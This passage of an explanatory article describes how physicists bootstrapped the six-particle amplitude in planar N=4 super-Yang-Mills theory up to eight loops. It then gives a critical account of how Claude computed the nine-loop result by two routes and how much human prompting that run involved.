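and their generalisations. Each constant that the physicists add to the space also brings in its products with all the functions of lower weight, so they want as few as possible. Of the 47 candidates up to weight 12, they found that they needed only five: $\zeta_4$, $\zeta_6$, $\zeta_8$, $\zeta_{10}$ and $\zeta_{12}$. At weight 6, for instance, there are 98 functions from the symbols, six from multiplying $\zeta_4$ by the weight-2 functions, and one from $\zeta_6$ itself, for a total of 105.

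They justify leaving the others out with a pattern called the coaction principle. Roughly, if a constant is missing at low weight, larger constants built from it should be missing at higher weight. Since $\zeta_3$ doesn't occur as a value at weight 3, $\zeta_3^2$ shouldn't occur at weight 6. But the three-loop MHV amplitude does contain $8\zeta_3^2$ at the point $u=v=w=1$. The physicists therefore divide the amplitude by one more factor, $\rho = 1 + 8\zeta_3^2 g^6 + \dots$, which removes that term. The same $\rho$ also works for the NMHV amplitude, which suggests that the fix isn't arbitrary.

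Together, these refinements make the problem much smaller. In a 2016 paper, Caron-Huot and colleagues counted 6,916 functions at four loops without the Steinmann relations and 839 with them. By 2019 the number had fallen to 372.

### Finding the amplitude among the candidates

The next three conditions apply to the amplitude itself.

The first constraint is *symmetry*. The planar MHV amplitude doesn't change if the particles' labels all move up by one or if their order reverses. These relabellings permute $u$, $v$ and $w$ in every possible way, so the answer has to be symmetric in all three. It also has to stay the same when the collision is reflected in a mirror.

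The *final-entry condition* comes from supersymmetry. The theory has a supersymmetric version of dual conformal symmetry, and one of its generators, $\bar Q$, acts on the amplitude as a first derivative. The result is an integral over an amplitude with one more particle and one fewer loop. For certain choices of derivative this integral is zero, and because derivatives act on the last letter, each such choice gives a rule about last letters. For the MHV amplitude, the last letter has to be one of

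$$\frac{1-u}{u},\quad \frac{1-v}{v},\quad \frac{1-w}{w},\quad y_u,\quad y_v,\quad y_w$$

The *collinear limit* is the case where two neighbouring particles fly in the same direction. They then behave like one particle, and the six-particle amplitude becomes a five-particle amplitude times a known factor for one particle splitting into two. The five-particle amplitude is known at every loop order, so the collinear limit is too. In this limit, the ratio $v$ goes to zero and $u+w$ goes to 1.

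These conditions are enough to finish the one-loop calculation by hand. The ansatz starts with the six functions of weight 2 and six unknowns. Symmetry forces the three dilogarithms to have the same coefficient, and the three squared logarithms too, which leaves two unknowns:

$$\alpha\left[\mathrm{Li}_2\left(1-\tfrac1u\right)+\mathrm{Li}_2\left(1-\tfrac1v\right)+\mathrm{Li}_2\left(1-\tfrac1w\right)\right] + \beta\left[\ln^2 a+\ln^2 b+\ln^2 c\right]$$

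The symbol of $\ln^2 a$ is $2\,a\otimes a$. Since $a$ can't be a last letter, $\beta$ is zero. In the collinear limit, the remaining expression becomes

$$\alpha\left[-\tfrac12\ln^2 v - \tfrac12\ln^2\tfrac{u}{w} - \tfrac{\pi^2}{3}\right]$$

The known limit is the same expression with $\alpha = 1$, so the one-loop amplitude is the sum of three dilogarithms. This calculation uses no Feynman diagrams.

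### High-energy and near-collinear data

From five loops on, the collinear limit leaves some MHV unknowns undetermined, so physicists need information from other special momenta.

In the *multi-Regge limit*, two particles collide at very high energy and produce four others whose speeds along the beam are widely separated. The ratio $u$ goes to 1 while $v$ and $w$ go to zero. Physicists must first take $u$ once around zero, because otherwise the corrections to the BDS formula vanish in this limit. The $L$-loop result is then a polynomial of degree $L-1$ in the large logarithm $\ln(1-u)$. The term with the highest power is the leading logarithm, the next is the next-to-leading logarithm, and so on.

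In this limit the amplitude has an exponential form, so lower loop orders determine every term with at least two powers of the large logarithm. Caron-Huot and colleagues found that those terms were enough to fix everything through five loops, so the bootstrap needed no outside data up to that point. The remaining two terms have exact formulas because the planar theory is integrable, meaning that some quantities can be solved exactly at any coupling. This sense of integrability is unrelated to the one about the order of derivatives.

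The same property supplies the *near-collinear expansion*, which describes what happens when two particles are almost parallel. It works because the amplitude is equivalent to a Wilson loop, a quantity that measures the gluon field around the edge of the momentum polygon. A tube of colour flux stretches across the polygon, and particle-like excitations can travel along it. A small number $T$ measures how far the momenta are from the collinear limit. A single excitation contributes at order $T$, while a pair of excitations, or two gluons bound together, contributes at order $T^2$. Physicists can calculate each contribution to any loop order, so in principle the expansion provides unlimited data.

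In their paper on six and seven loops, Caron-Huot and colleagues recorded how many unknowns remained after they imposed each condition. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for the MHV amplitude and the second for NMHV.

| After imposing | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops | 6 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function space only | 6 | 27 | 105 | 372 | 1,214 | 3,692 |
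| Symmetry | 2 / 4 | 7 / 16 | 22 / 56 | 66 / 190 | 197 / 602 | 567 / 1,795 |
| Final entry | 1 / 1 | 4 / 3 | 11 / 6 | 30 / 16 | 85 / 39 | 236 / 102 |
| Collinear limit | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 17 |
| Multi-Regge, leading logarithm | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Multi-Regge, next-to-leading | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Multi-Regge, all terms | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
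| Near-collinear, order $T$ | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Near-collinear, order $T^2$ | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The numbers leave out up to three unknowns that belong to $\rho$, which the multi-Regge terms fully determine. The six-loop figures of 3,692 and 1,795 are also slightly uncertain, because the physicists didn't have a complete set of weight-12 functions. They imposed the conditions in a different order at seven loops, so they left that case out of their table, but they reported 17 unknowns in the symbol after the collinear limit.

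Once a column reaches zero, the conditions further down become tests. At four loops, for example, the collinear limit already determines the MHV amplitude apart from $\rho$, so the multi-Regge and near-collinear results could have contradicted it, but they didn't. This is good evidence for the unproven assumptions, such as the alphabet and the extended Steinmann relations, at least at the loop orders in the table.

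At six loops, one coefficient in the MHV amplitude remained unknown until near the end of the calculation. It multiplies a function that vanishes in both the collinear and multi-Regge limits and is too small near the collinear limit to contribute at order $T$. No function in the space behaves like this below weight 12, so the problem had never come up before. The contribution of two bound gluons at order $T^2$ determined the coefficient.

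Physicists had noticed a relation between the MHV amplitude at a given loop order and the NMHV amplitude one order lower, and it had held through five loops. Relying on it at six loops would have given them the wrong value for this coefficient.

A similar unknown remained at seven loops, where the near-collinear calculation was demanding, so Caron-Huot and colleagues looked at what happens when $u$, $v$ and $w$ all go to zero. Through six loops, the remainder function grew only quadratically in the logarithms of these variables. The leftover function grew much faster, with terms like $\ln^6 u\,\ln^4 v\,\ln^4 w$, so they chose its coefficient to keep the remainder function's growth quadratic. This was again a guess from a pattern, but they then checked the result against the near-collinear data, and it agreed.

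### Where the computing goes

Caron-Huot and colleagues say that "the main computational challenge" is building the function space, and that once it is built, there are more than enough physical constraints to determine the answer.

The computer stores each function through its derivatives, as nine combinations of functions from the weight below, rather than as a list of words. Those functions have their own derivatives in the weight below that. This keeps the numbers manageable, but each new weight still requires a large system of equations. According to the published counts, there are 1,887 symbols at weight 11. Attaching each of the nine letters to each symbol gives 16,983 unknowns at weight 12. Integrability imposes 26 relations on the last two letters, and the extended Steinmann relations add three. All 29 must hold separately for each of the 1,085 symbols of weight 10, which makes 31,465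 equations. Solving them gives the 3,224 symbols in the table.

The function space grows about threefold with each loop. The standard way to solve linear equations is Gaussian elimination, which uses each equation in turn to eliminate an unknown from the rest. The work grows roughly as the cube of the number of unknowns, so tripling the unknowns means about 27 times as much work. In practice most of the coefficients are zero, and good software can take advantage of this, though elimination tends to turn zeros into nonzero coefficients.

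The solution also has to be exact. With rounded decimals, a computer can't reliably distinguish zero from a small nonzero number, and a mistake can produce the wrong number of functions. Exact fractions avoid this problem, but each elimination step multiplies and adds fractions from earlier steps, so in a system with thousands of equations the numerators and denominators can reach thousands of digits.

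Physicists get around this by doing the arithmetic modulo a prime number $p$, which means keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. Every number then stays below $p$, however many steps the calculation takes. Division still works because every nonzero remainder has an inverse. For example, when solving $3x = 2$ with $p = 101$, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 34, because $3\times 34 = 102$, which leaves remainder 1. This gives $x = 68$. Physicists then recover the fraction by looking for a small numerator and denominator that give the same remainder. Here $3\times 68 = 204$, which leaves remainder 2, so $x = 2/3$.

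Real calculations use much larger primes, and if one prime isn't large enough to identify the fractions, physicists repeat the calculation with others and combine the remainders. The runs are independent, so different computers can do them at the same time. Physicists can also check the reconstructed answer with an additional prime. Caron-Huot and colleagues name several programs that use this kind of arithmetic, including SageMath and SpaSM. Dixon describes the same procedure for the linear equations that arise in calculating Feynman diagrams, so it isn't limited to the bootstrap.

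Comparing the ansatz with known limits also requires working out how each function in the space behaves in those limits. Caron-Huot and colleagues did this for the multi-Regge limit for every function through weight 11, where they needed 3,259 simpler functions to express the results.

It helps to impose some conditions early. Only six of the nine letters can end a word in the MHV amplitude, so for seven loops the physicists built only the weight-14 functions with those endings. Another way to save work is to build words from both ends. Pagès illustrates this with the three-particle form factor. At one loop, its words start with one of three letters ($a$, $b$ or $c$) and end with one of three others ($d$, $e$ or $f$), so a three-by-three table contains the whole symbol:

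$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 & -2 \\ -2 & 0 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for the first letters and the columns for the last. At higher loops, each row stands for an allowed beginning and each column for an allowed ending, and the entries are the unknowns. For the form factor at nine loops, Pagès combines 1,251 beginnings of eight letters with 809 endings of ten letters. This gives about a million unknowns, compared with about 30 billion words with nonzero coefficients. In May 2026, Pagès still listed solving the equations for those unknowns as the remaining problem.

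## How did physicists reach eight loops, and why did nine look out of reach?

Physicists took twelve years to get from three loops to eight. Most of the jumps came when somebody found a condition that made the problem smaller, and the last one came from a way to start with a different calculation. For the MHV amplitude, the record went like this:

| Loops | Year | New ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2011, full function in 2013 | An ansatz built from the nine letters of the two-loop answer |
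| 4 | 2014 | More data from the multi-Regge limit |
| 5 | 2016 | Steinmann relations |
| 6 and 7 | 2019 | Extended Steinmann relations and the coaction principle |
| 8 | 2023 | Antipodal duality and the eight-loop form factor |

The nine letters go back to 2010, when Alexander Goncharov, Marcus Spradlin, Cristian Vergu and Anastasia Volovich rewrote the two-loop answer using its symbol. (Volovich also proposed nine loops as a yardstick at Lancefest.) Dixon, James Drummond and Johannes Henn assumed that the same letters would be enough at three loops. Von Hippel co-wrote the 2013 paper on the full three-loop function.

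At that stage the method still depended heavily on outside information. *Bootstrapping six-gluon scattering in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (2014), a review of the work up to four loops, calls data from the near-collinear and multi-Regge limits essential. By 2019 the stronger conditions had removed so many candidates that physicists could fix the amplitude through five loops using only the collinear and multi-Regge limits, without the near-collinear expansion.

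The same approach at eight loops would have required functions of weight 16, but physicists had a complete set only through weight 11. Dixon and Liu avoided building the rest by starting from the three-particle form factor, which had already been calculated to eight loops in other work.

### The eight-loop form factor

The three-particle form factor, which resembles a Higgs boson decaying into three gluons, is simpler than the six-particle amplitude because it depends on only two variables. Dividing the squared total momentum of each pair of gluons by that of all three gives the ratios $u$, $v$ and $w$, which add up to 1, so only two are independent. Three of the six letters, $a=u/(vw)$, $b$ and $c$, have the same form as in the amplitude. The other three are $d=(1-u)/u$ and its counterparts for $v$ and $w$, $e$ and $f$.

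Dixon, Andrew McLeod and Matthias Wilhelm reached five loops by the end of 2020. Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues reached eight in *Bootstrapping a Stress-Tensor Form Factor through Eight Loops* (2022).

The physicists built the symbol from both ends. From the $L$-loop symbol, they could read off every linear relation among the last $L$ letters of its words and use it to constrain the endings at the next loop order. Six letters make about 1.7 million strings of length eight, but by eight loops the physicists had found that only 279 endings of that length are independent. Joining the beginnings to the endings took the most computation, because the rules for neighbouring letters must also hold across the join.

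Getting enough physical data became less of a problem at higher loops. At seven loops, 70 unknowns were left after the collinear limit, and the physicists needed three rounds of near-collinear data to fix them. At eight loops, only six were left, and one round was enough. Dixon and colleagues expected nine loops to need equally little data, but the linear algebra stood in the way.

### Reading words backwards

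After finishing the eight-loop form factor, the same four physicists noticed a connection between it and the six-particle amplitude. They called it antipodal duality in *Folding Amplitudes into Form Factors* (Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues, 2021), after the antipode, a mathematical operation that reverses the order of the letters in every word of a symbol.

Physicists put hats on the amplitude's variables to keep the two quantities apart. The amplitude's ratios are then $\hat u$, $\hat v$ and $\hat w$, and its letters $\hat a$ to $\hat f$ have the same definitions as above, with hats on everything. To turn a form factor word into an amplitude word, reverse it and then replace the letters:

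$$a\to\hat d,\quad b\to\hat e,\quad c\to\hat f,\quad d\to\sqrt{\hat a},\quad e\to\sqrt{\hat b},\quad f\to\sqrt{\hat c}$$

The one-loop form factor contains the word $a\otimes e$ with coefficient $-1$. (Pagès has $-2$ in the one-loop table because the letters there are the square roots of $a$, $b$ and $c$.) The duality gives

$$-\,a\otimes e\;\to\;-\,e\otimes a\;\to\;-\sqrt{\hat b}\otimes\hat d\;=\;-\tfrac12\,\hat b\otimes\hat d$$

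The square root becomes a factor of ½, as in a logarithm. The result is one of the two words in the symbol of $\mathrm{Li}_2(1-1/\hat u)$, and the form factor's other five words give the rest of the one-loop amplitude. At two loops, $4\,a\otimes e\otimes e\otimes e$ becomes $\tfrac12\,\hat b\otimes\hat b\otimes\hat b\otimes\hat d$, because the three square roots contribute a factor of ⅛.

The duality can't supply the whole amplitude, because the amplitude depends on three variables and the form factor on only two. It covers only the momenta for which the square of $\hat u+\hat v+\hat w-1$ equals four times the product of the three ratios. This condition defines a two-dimensional surface in the space of $\hat u$, $\hat v$ and $\hat w$. On this surface, all the momenta fit into three of the four dimensions of spacetime, so reflecting the collision in a mirror changes nothing. The letters $y_u$,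 $y_v$ and $y_w$ all equal 1 there and drop out of the symbol, which leaves six letters, the same number as for the form factor.

Dixon and colleagues confirmed the duality for the symbols through seven loops, where there are about 93 million words to compare. They had no physical explanation for it. The first letters of a symbol describe discontinuities and the last letters describe derivatives, and there is no obvious reason why the two should trade places. Physicists had also been misled before by a simpler relation between the same two quantities, which holds at two loops but fails beyond that. The duality did explain a puzzling feature of the form factor, which obeys rules about neighbouring letters that look like Steinmann relations but don't follow from them. These rules are the amplitude's extended Steinmann relations read backwards.

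### From the surface to all momenta

Dixon and Liu began by reversing the eight-loop symbol, which has 1,671,656,292 words. They did this in pieces, using the relations among endings to avoid writing out the whole symbol at once. They then counted the words on the amplitude side and got the same total.

Next they had to restore the three $y$ letters. They split each word into its first eleven letters and its last five, and found 424 independent endings. For the 108 endings without a $y$, the surface already gave the complete answer, including any $y$ letters earlier in the word, because the functions they needed have no ambiguity below weight 12. They worked out the other 316 using the rules for neighbouring letters. Under one such rule, two words have the same coefficient if they differ only in that one has $\hat u\otimes y_u$ where the other has $y_u\otimes\hat u$. The known coefficient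 of a word with $y_u$ just before the last five letters therefore gives the unknown coefficient of a word with $y_u$ among them.

Solving for all 316 endings together would have involved 236,175 unknowns. Dixon and Liu instead worked in layers, according to where the $y$ letters appeared. The largest system they had to solve for the symbol had 58,128 unknowns, and they solved it modulo several primes.

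Three unknowns remained. They multiply functions that are zero everywhere on the surface, so the form factor contains no information about them. No such functions exist through five loops. There is one at six loops, three at seven and nine at eight, and symmetry reduces the nine to three. Physicists know how the amplitude behaves at every loop order when $\hat u$, $\hat v$ and $\hat w$ all go to zero, and this fixed two of the unknowns. Dixon and Liu found the last one while restoring the constants that the symbol drops, and they needed near-collinear data for only one constant.

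The amplitude then passed every test against the remaining near-collinear data, the multi-Regge limit and several other limits. This agreement also supports the duality that Dixon and Liu had assumed at eight loops. At $\hat u=\hat v=\hat w=1$ the eight-loop amplitude is about −47.7 million, or −13.9 times the seven-loop value. The ratio between successive loop orders has been moving slowly towards −16, as physicists would expect if the series converges up to a coupling of 1/16.

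### What nine loops would have cost

To use the duality again, physicists needed the nine-loop form factor. In April 2026 Dixon still gave eight loops as the limit.

In 2024 Cai, Dixon and their colleagues wrote that the bootstrap for the form factor "becomes infeasible beyond about loop L = 9", because the computation required grows at least 16-fold with each loop. This estimate gives a growth factor but not a number of processor-hours, and taken literally it puts nine loops at the edge of what the method can do. For the six-particle amplitude, Dixon and Liu did not estimate in their conclusions how much computation another loop would require. Von Hippel wrote in August that known methods would need a lot more computing power.

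The published counts give a rough estimate of the work needed to compute the amplitude directly. If the function space keeps tripling with each loop, building the weight-18 functions from those of weight 17 would involve about 450,000 unknowns, compared with 16,983 at weight 12. The work in ordinary Gaussian elimination grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so this step would take about 19,000 times as much. Restricting the last letters and using the many zeros would reduce the work, but physicists would also have to build the functions at all the weights in between.

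The form factor looked more manageable. In *Another 8 Loop Form Factor in Planar N=4 SYM*, a December talk, Dixon (2025) described a related form factor with a different operator. He and Zhenjie Li had solved for 602,485 unknowns, 504,153 of them in the symbol, and needed only one ten-digit prime to recover the exact fractions. The nine-loop symbol that Pagès set up five months later has 1,012,059 unknowns, only about twice as many as that eight-loop symbol. The number of unknowns isn't a complete measure of difficulty, because elimination can create enough nonzero numbers to exhaust a computer's memory. Still, the comparison suggests that nine loops was less remote than a 16-fold increase in computation makes it sound.

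### Training transformers on symbols

Dixon's collaboration was meanwhile trying to get past eight loops with machine learning. In their 2024 paper, Cai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to take a word from the form factor's symbol and predict its coefficient. The networks were small, with 4.5 to 245 million adjustable parameters, and the physicists trained them only on symbols. They then tested them on words left out of the training data:

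| Task | Share of the symbol used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the coefficient zero? (five loops) | 57% | 99.96% |
| Is the coefficient zero? (six loops) | 6% | 99.97% |
| Predict a nonzero coefficient (five loops) | 62% | 99.5% |
| Predict a nonzero coefficient (six loops) | 98% | 99.3% |
| Predict a nonzero coefficient (seven loops, compressed) | over 99% | 99.1% |
| Predict a nonzero coefficient (seven loops, compressed) | about 41% | 94.9% |

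The first task is easy because simple rules about neighbouring letters explain most of the zeros. On the harder task, the networks learned the sizes of the coefficients well before their signs. For a long stretch of training at six loops, they got more than 95% of the sizes right but did no better than chance on the signs.

None of this produces a new loop order, because the training data comes from the answer at that order. Even a network that was 99% accurate at nine loops would get about 300 million of the 30 billion coefficients wrong. The physicists therefore also looked for ways to predict one loop order from the one below. Striking two letters out of a six-loop word leaves a word of the right length for five loops, and there are 66 ways to do it. Given the five-loop coefficients of these shortened words, a transformer could predict the six-loop coefficient with more than 98% accuracy.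 But it was trained on hundreds of thousands of six-loop examples, and nobody had any nine-loop examples.

These experiments inspired a search for exact patterns, which the collaboration published in *Recurrent Features of Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super Yang-Mills Theory* (2025). In Dixon's slides, for example, the word consisting of one $a$ followed only by $f$s has the coefficients −2, 8, −96, 1920 and −53,760 at one to five loops. They fit the formula

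$$c_L = (-2)^L\,\frac{[2(L-1)]!}{(L-1)!}$$

which the seven- and eight-loop results confirmed. At nine loops it gives −265,686,220,800. That settles one word. The physicists found hundreds of similar sequences for words that begin with any eight letters and continue with only $f$s, but these are less secure. Each involves a cubic polynomial with four unknown numbers, which the physicists fitted to the results at five, six, seven and eight loops. There was no loop order left over to test the fit.

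In a talk at Michigan State University in April 2026, Dixon said that the collaboration didn't know most of the nine-loop symbol, but knew enough linear relations to check any symbol an AI model might propose. He called this a "challenge to the AI community" on a slide, four months before von Hippel issued his. The plan was to train new models on the relations, with the known sequences as a starting point. His slides also included the question "Will this work?"

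Pagès described the next steps at the University of Michigan on 19 May. The new training method gives the model a whole relation with some parts hidden, which it has to fill in, but it had produced only preliminary results. Another problem was how to choose the independent beginnings and endings. A good choice gives short equations with small whole numbers, and Pagès proposed treating the search for one as a game that a reinforcement-learning program could play, swapping one ending for another at each move.

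In the last part of the talk, titled "Solving loop 9", Pagès had a single matrix equation left to solve, $A\cdot x=b$, and hadn't settled on a method. One option was to work modulo primes, as at eight loops. Another was mixed integer linear programming, a family of methods that search directly for whole-number solutions. Elsewhere in the talk, Pagès argued that the "trillions of data" at eight loops and above make ordinary linear solvers impractical, but that figure counts every possible word, not the unknowns in the compressed equation.

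A separate group, Velie, Jha and colleagues, combined a transformer with the exact relations in *Learning Scattering Amplitudes with Transformer Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They had the network suggest a coefficient, used the relations to work out everything that followed from it, and abandoned any guess that led to a contradiction. Starting from 5% of the coefficients, they recovered the complete five-loop form factor symbol, which has 12,543 words in their compressed form. The relations alone filled in roughly 70% of the words before the search guessed anything. The group took the initial 5% from the known answer, whereas at nine loops it would have to come from formulas that hold at every loop order. They submitted the paper on 19 September 2026, six days before Anthropic published the nine-loop result. In a note added afterwards, they wrote that their method uses much less computing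 power but that they had not yet tried it at nine loops.

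## What did Claude do, and how much did people help?

Liam Fitzpatrick and Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, physicists at Anthropic, gave Claude the problem in August. Claude calculated the nine-loop answer twice, once by bootstrapping the amplitude directly and once through the form factor. It wrote programs that carried out the methods Dixon and his co-authors had published, rather than training a neural network on symbols, as Dixon's collaboration was trying to do.

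### From the challenge to publication

Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that "some folks at Anthropic" read his August post and decided to attempt one of the problems in it. 新智元 and 张 both report that the two physicists told him at the end of the month that they had solved it. In the guest post, von Hippel describes the challenge as "beaten a month later". If Anthropic's staff started after reading his post, they had a little over three weeks.

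| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Von Hippel posts the challenge |
| End of August | Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma tell him that Claude has the answer |
| 1 September | Anthropic's team contacts Dixon and asks him to check it |
| Mid-September | Dixon finishes checking, after about two weeks |
| 17 September | Song He, Jirong Jing and Xiang Li publish symbols for two to nine loops |
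| 25 September | Anthropic publishes the guest post |

Song He, whose group calculated nine-loop symbols, works at the Institute of Theoretical Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to 新智元, von Hippel heard from the group only days after hearing from Anthropic. The group published first, by eight days.

Anthropic's staff contacted Dixon only after Claude had the answer, and von Hippel wrote that this left him "more than a little blindsided". He has since asked them to contact one of the scientists involved before they try any of his other problems. The late contact also means that Dixon, who knew the eight-loop calculation best, did not advise on the run.

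The two physicists seem to have run the model, Claude Fable 5.1, shortly before outsiders could use it. 新智元 gives its release date as 1 September, and unless that date is wrong, they had told von Hippel about the result before the release. 张, however, calls it a public model, and von Hippel emphasized that Anthropic hadn't used an internal one. The timing only slightly weakens von Hippel's argument. He thought that scientists would soon try similar problems with the same model and would notice if Anthropic had exaggerated, and they could do so from September.

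### One prompt and some reminders

The two physicists ran the model in Claude Science, Anthropic's platform for researchers. A language model by itself only produces text. The platform lets it run programs, look at the results, correct its mistakes and work on one task for a long time, as the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026) explains in *Claude самостоятельно решил задачу квантовой физики за прежним пределом человеческих расчётов*. The person sets a goal, and the model divides it into steps.

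Claude's goal, given in one line, was to compute the six-particle, or hexagon, amplitude of planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops. The Chinese version of the prompt reproduced by 新智元 names no method or paper, but it contains a strong hint for anyone who has read the literature, because "hexagon functions" is the specialists' name for the function space in which they bootstrap this amplitude.

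One of the researchers then told Claude that they were going to bed and would be away for several hours. They asked it to keep working unless they stopped it, and to report its progress every four to six hours. SecurityLab also describes the later messages as mostly requests to continue and give occasional updates. So Claude received more than the single prompt that some accounts mention, but the extra messages seem to have contained little or no physics. They may still have helped, because a model working on a long task can stop too early, with a partial result or a question, and a person who tells it to go on has decided that the work is worth continuing.

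The bedtime message may also explain why some accounts make the calculation sound like a single night's work. That night was only the researcher's first long absence, and 张 and 新智元 both write that Claude ran for several days. A third figure, about a week on 96 processor cores, covers only the Python programs for the direct bootstrap. 新智元 presents it as an equivalent amount of rented computing, so it need not equal the length of the whole run.

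Schwartz had needed 50 to 60 hours to guide an earlier Claude model through his collider calculation. The nine-loop run took far less guidance, if Anthropic's account of it is accurate. Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that he had not seen the model's logs and "didn't start out skeptical". He believed the two physicists because they could look up details on the spot when he asked, they didn't seem to be pushing a polished message, and the run was roughly what he would have expected from Claude Science.

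The prompt is public, unlike the one for OpenAI's gluon result. The press accounts mention no failed attempts, but they don't describe the run in enough detail to rule them out. A success after ten failed runs, or after failures on the other problems in von Hippel's list, would be weaker evidence that Claude is reliable than a success on the first try.

### The direct bootstrap

Claude did one of its two calculations with the bootstrap that Caron-Huot and colleagues had applied at six and seven loops. This method does not require antipodal duality or the form factor.

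At nine loops the functions have weight 18, but the complete set on SLAC's *Cosmically Normalized Six-Point Amplitudes*, the data page for the 2019 and 2023 papers, stops at weight 11. One way to cover the remaining seven weights is to build every function in between. Another is to join the known beginnings to a restricted set of endings, much as Dixon and Liu did at eight loops.

新智元 and SecurityLab both report that Claude wrote the programs for this calculation in Python with SymPy, a free library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy works with exact expressions, as the bootstrap requires, but the choice is a little surprising because it is a general-purpose library. SpaSM, one of the programs that Caron-Huot and colleagues named, specialises in large systems of equations whose coefficients are mostly zero.

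There was probably another difficulty besides the algebra. At six and seven loops, one unknown in the MHV amplitude remained after nearly every condition had been applied, and larger function spaces can contain more such unknowns. To get a unique answer at nine loops, Claude therefore needed both the function space and information about the amplitude in special limits, worked out to nine loops.

### The calculation through the form factor

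The other calculation followed the route that Dixon and Liu took at eight loops. Claude first had to find the nine-loop form factor, which nobody had published, and then turn it into the amplitude.

The first stage involved no Feynman integrals. As 新智元 describes it, Claude wrote the problem as one very large system of linear equations and solved it with whole numbers, repeating the work with several large primes as a check. The first obstacle was memory. With the older method there would have been 1.85 million unknowns, and the equations did not fit into the computer. (Pagès had counted about a million unknowns for the same symbol in May. The number depends on how one chooses the beginnings and endings of words and on which conditions one imposes first.)

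Claude got the number of unknowns down to 76,000. According to 新智元, it used antipodal duality to "guess" part of the answer in advance and symmetry to remove more unknowns.

Symmetry helps because it forces many coefficients to be equal. At one loop, the form factor has six words, and swapping the three gluons turns any of them into any other, so six unknowns become one. Three gluons have six orderings, so at higher loops symmetry can reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of about six. The total reduction was about 24-fold. If the figure of 1.85 million doesn't already account for symmetry, the guess from the duality contributed the remaining factor of about four.

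The duality can supply part of the answer because it reverses words. The end of a form factor word corresponds to the beginning of an amplitude word, and physicists know a lot about how amplitude words begin. For example, the extended Steinmann relations forbid an amplitude word from beginning with $\hat a\otimes\hat b$. Reversing the word and replacing the letters turns this into a rule that no form factor word may end in $e\otimes d$. Physicists already knew that rule, but the same translation works for much longer strings of letters, so the published functions through weight 11 contain information about the last eleven letters of an eighteen-letter form factor word. Claude probably used this kind of information, although 新智元 doesn't explain how the guess worked.

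Reducing the number of unknowns from 1.85 million to 76,000 meant the equations needed much less memory. Stored as a full square table with eight bytes per entry, they would take up 27 terabytes before the reduction and 46 gigabytes after it, small enough for the memory of a single large server. Real tables need less space at the start because most entries are zero, but elimination fills many of them in. Claude then applied the remaining conditions to the smaller system in rounds until only one solution was left.

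In the second stage, Claude used the duality to translate the form factor into the amplitude on the surface, then extended the result to all momenta. Dixon and Liu had found "remarkably few ambiguities" in that extension at eight loops.

They had used the duality only to translate a finished form factor, but Claude also used it to find the form factor. If the duality failed at nine loops, the guess could have been wrong before the translation, though a wrong guess would probably have left the equations with no solution.

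### What the two calculations have in common

In each calculation, Claude used a different system of equations and searched for the answer in a different function space. Only one of the calculations needed the duality. The agreement between the results counts as a check because these differences are substantial.

The calculations still share some assumptions. Both use the nine-letter alphabet, since the form factor calculation has to restore the letters missing on the surface. Both also use the amplitude's rules about neighbouring letters, which physicists have conjectured but not proved for all loop orders. If a tenth letter first appeared at nine loops, neither calculation would have included it.

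The two calculations also likely share some of the data from special limits. The form factor gives no information about functions that are zero everywhere on the surface, and there are presumably more of these at nine loops than at eight. The second calculation has to get their coefficients from the amplitude's behaviour in known limits, which also provide the direct bootstrap's final information.

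The same model wrote both sets of programs after learning the method from the same group's papers. If it misunderstood a definition or copied a misprint, the mistake could have affected both results. Two separate human teams would be less likely to make the same mistake, but they too would have started from these papers.

### What the result files contain

Anthropic's team published the full set of results, with reference values and a description of the checks, according to SecurityLab. 张 adds that the files are on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. The files do not include the programs Claude wrote for the calculation. Other physicists can therefore test the answer but would have to write their own code to repeat the calculation.

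Claude delivered the answer in the format that Dixon's group already used for its results. According to 新智元, Dixon guessed that this was a courtesy to the group. The shared format meant that he could compare Claude's files with his own.

SLAC's data page explains the format. Each amplitude is a list of its first derivatives together with its value at the point $u=v=w=1$. The derivatives determine a function up to a constant, and the value at one point determines the constant. At one loop, the derivatives of the amplitude's sum of three dilogarithms, here called $F$, fit on one line:

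$$dF = \ln u \; d\ln\tfrac{1-u}{u} + \ln v \; d\ln\tfrac{1-v}{v} + \ln w \; d\ln\tfrac{1-w}{w}$$

At $u=v=w=1$ each dilogarithm is $\mathrm{Li}_2(0)$, so $F$ is zero there. This value and the derivatives of $F$ specify the whole one-loop function. At nine loops, functions of weight 17 replace the three logarithms.

The files cover the MHV amplitude but not the harder NMHV one. The second method leads naturally to MHV, because the antipodal duality that Dixon and Liu used relates the form factor to the MHV amplitude.

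Two very different numbers have circulated for the size of the answer. The larger one, which 新智元 gives as more than 30 billion, counts terms on the surface where the duality holds. It matches the number of words Pagès had predicted for the form factor, because the duality turns each form factor word into one amplitude word. The full symbol has still more words, because away from the surface some words contain $y$ letters.

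The smaller number, 107,053, counts the nonzero coefficients that matched in both calculations. 张 rounds it to "more than 100,000". There are far too few for these to be the coefficients of individual words, so they presumably belong to a compressed form of the symbol, like the small table for the one-loop form factor, which has six nonzero entries. In a larger table of this kind, one entry can contribute to many words.

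The two calculations don't overlap completely. SecurityLab notes that Claude computed the full amplitude as a function only once, which suggests that the 107,053 coefficients describe only the symbol. Claude also had to determine the constants that the symbol drops. No second complete calculation confirms them, although the team checked individual parts in other ways.

### Who supplied what

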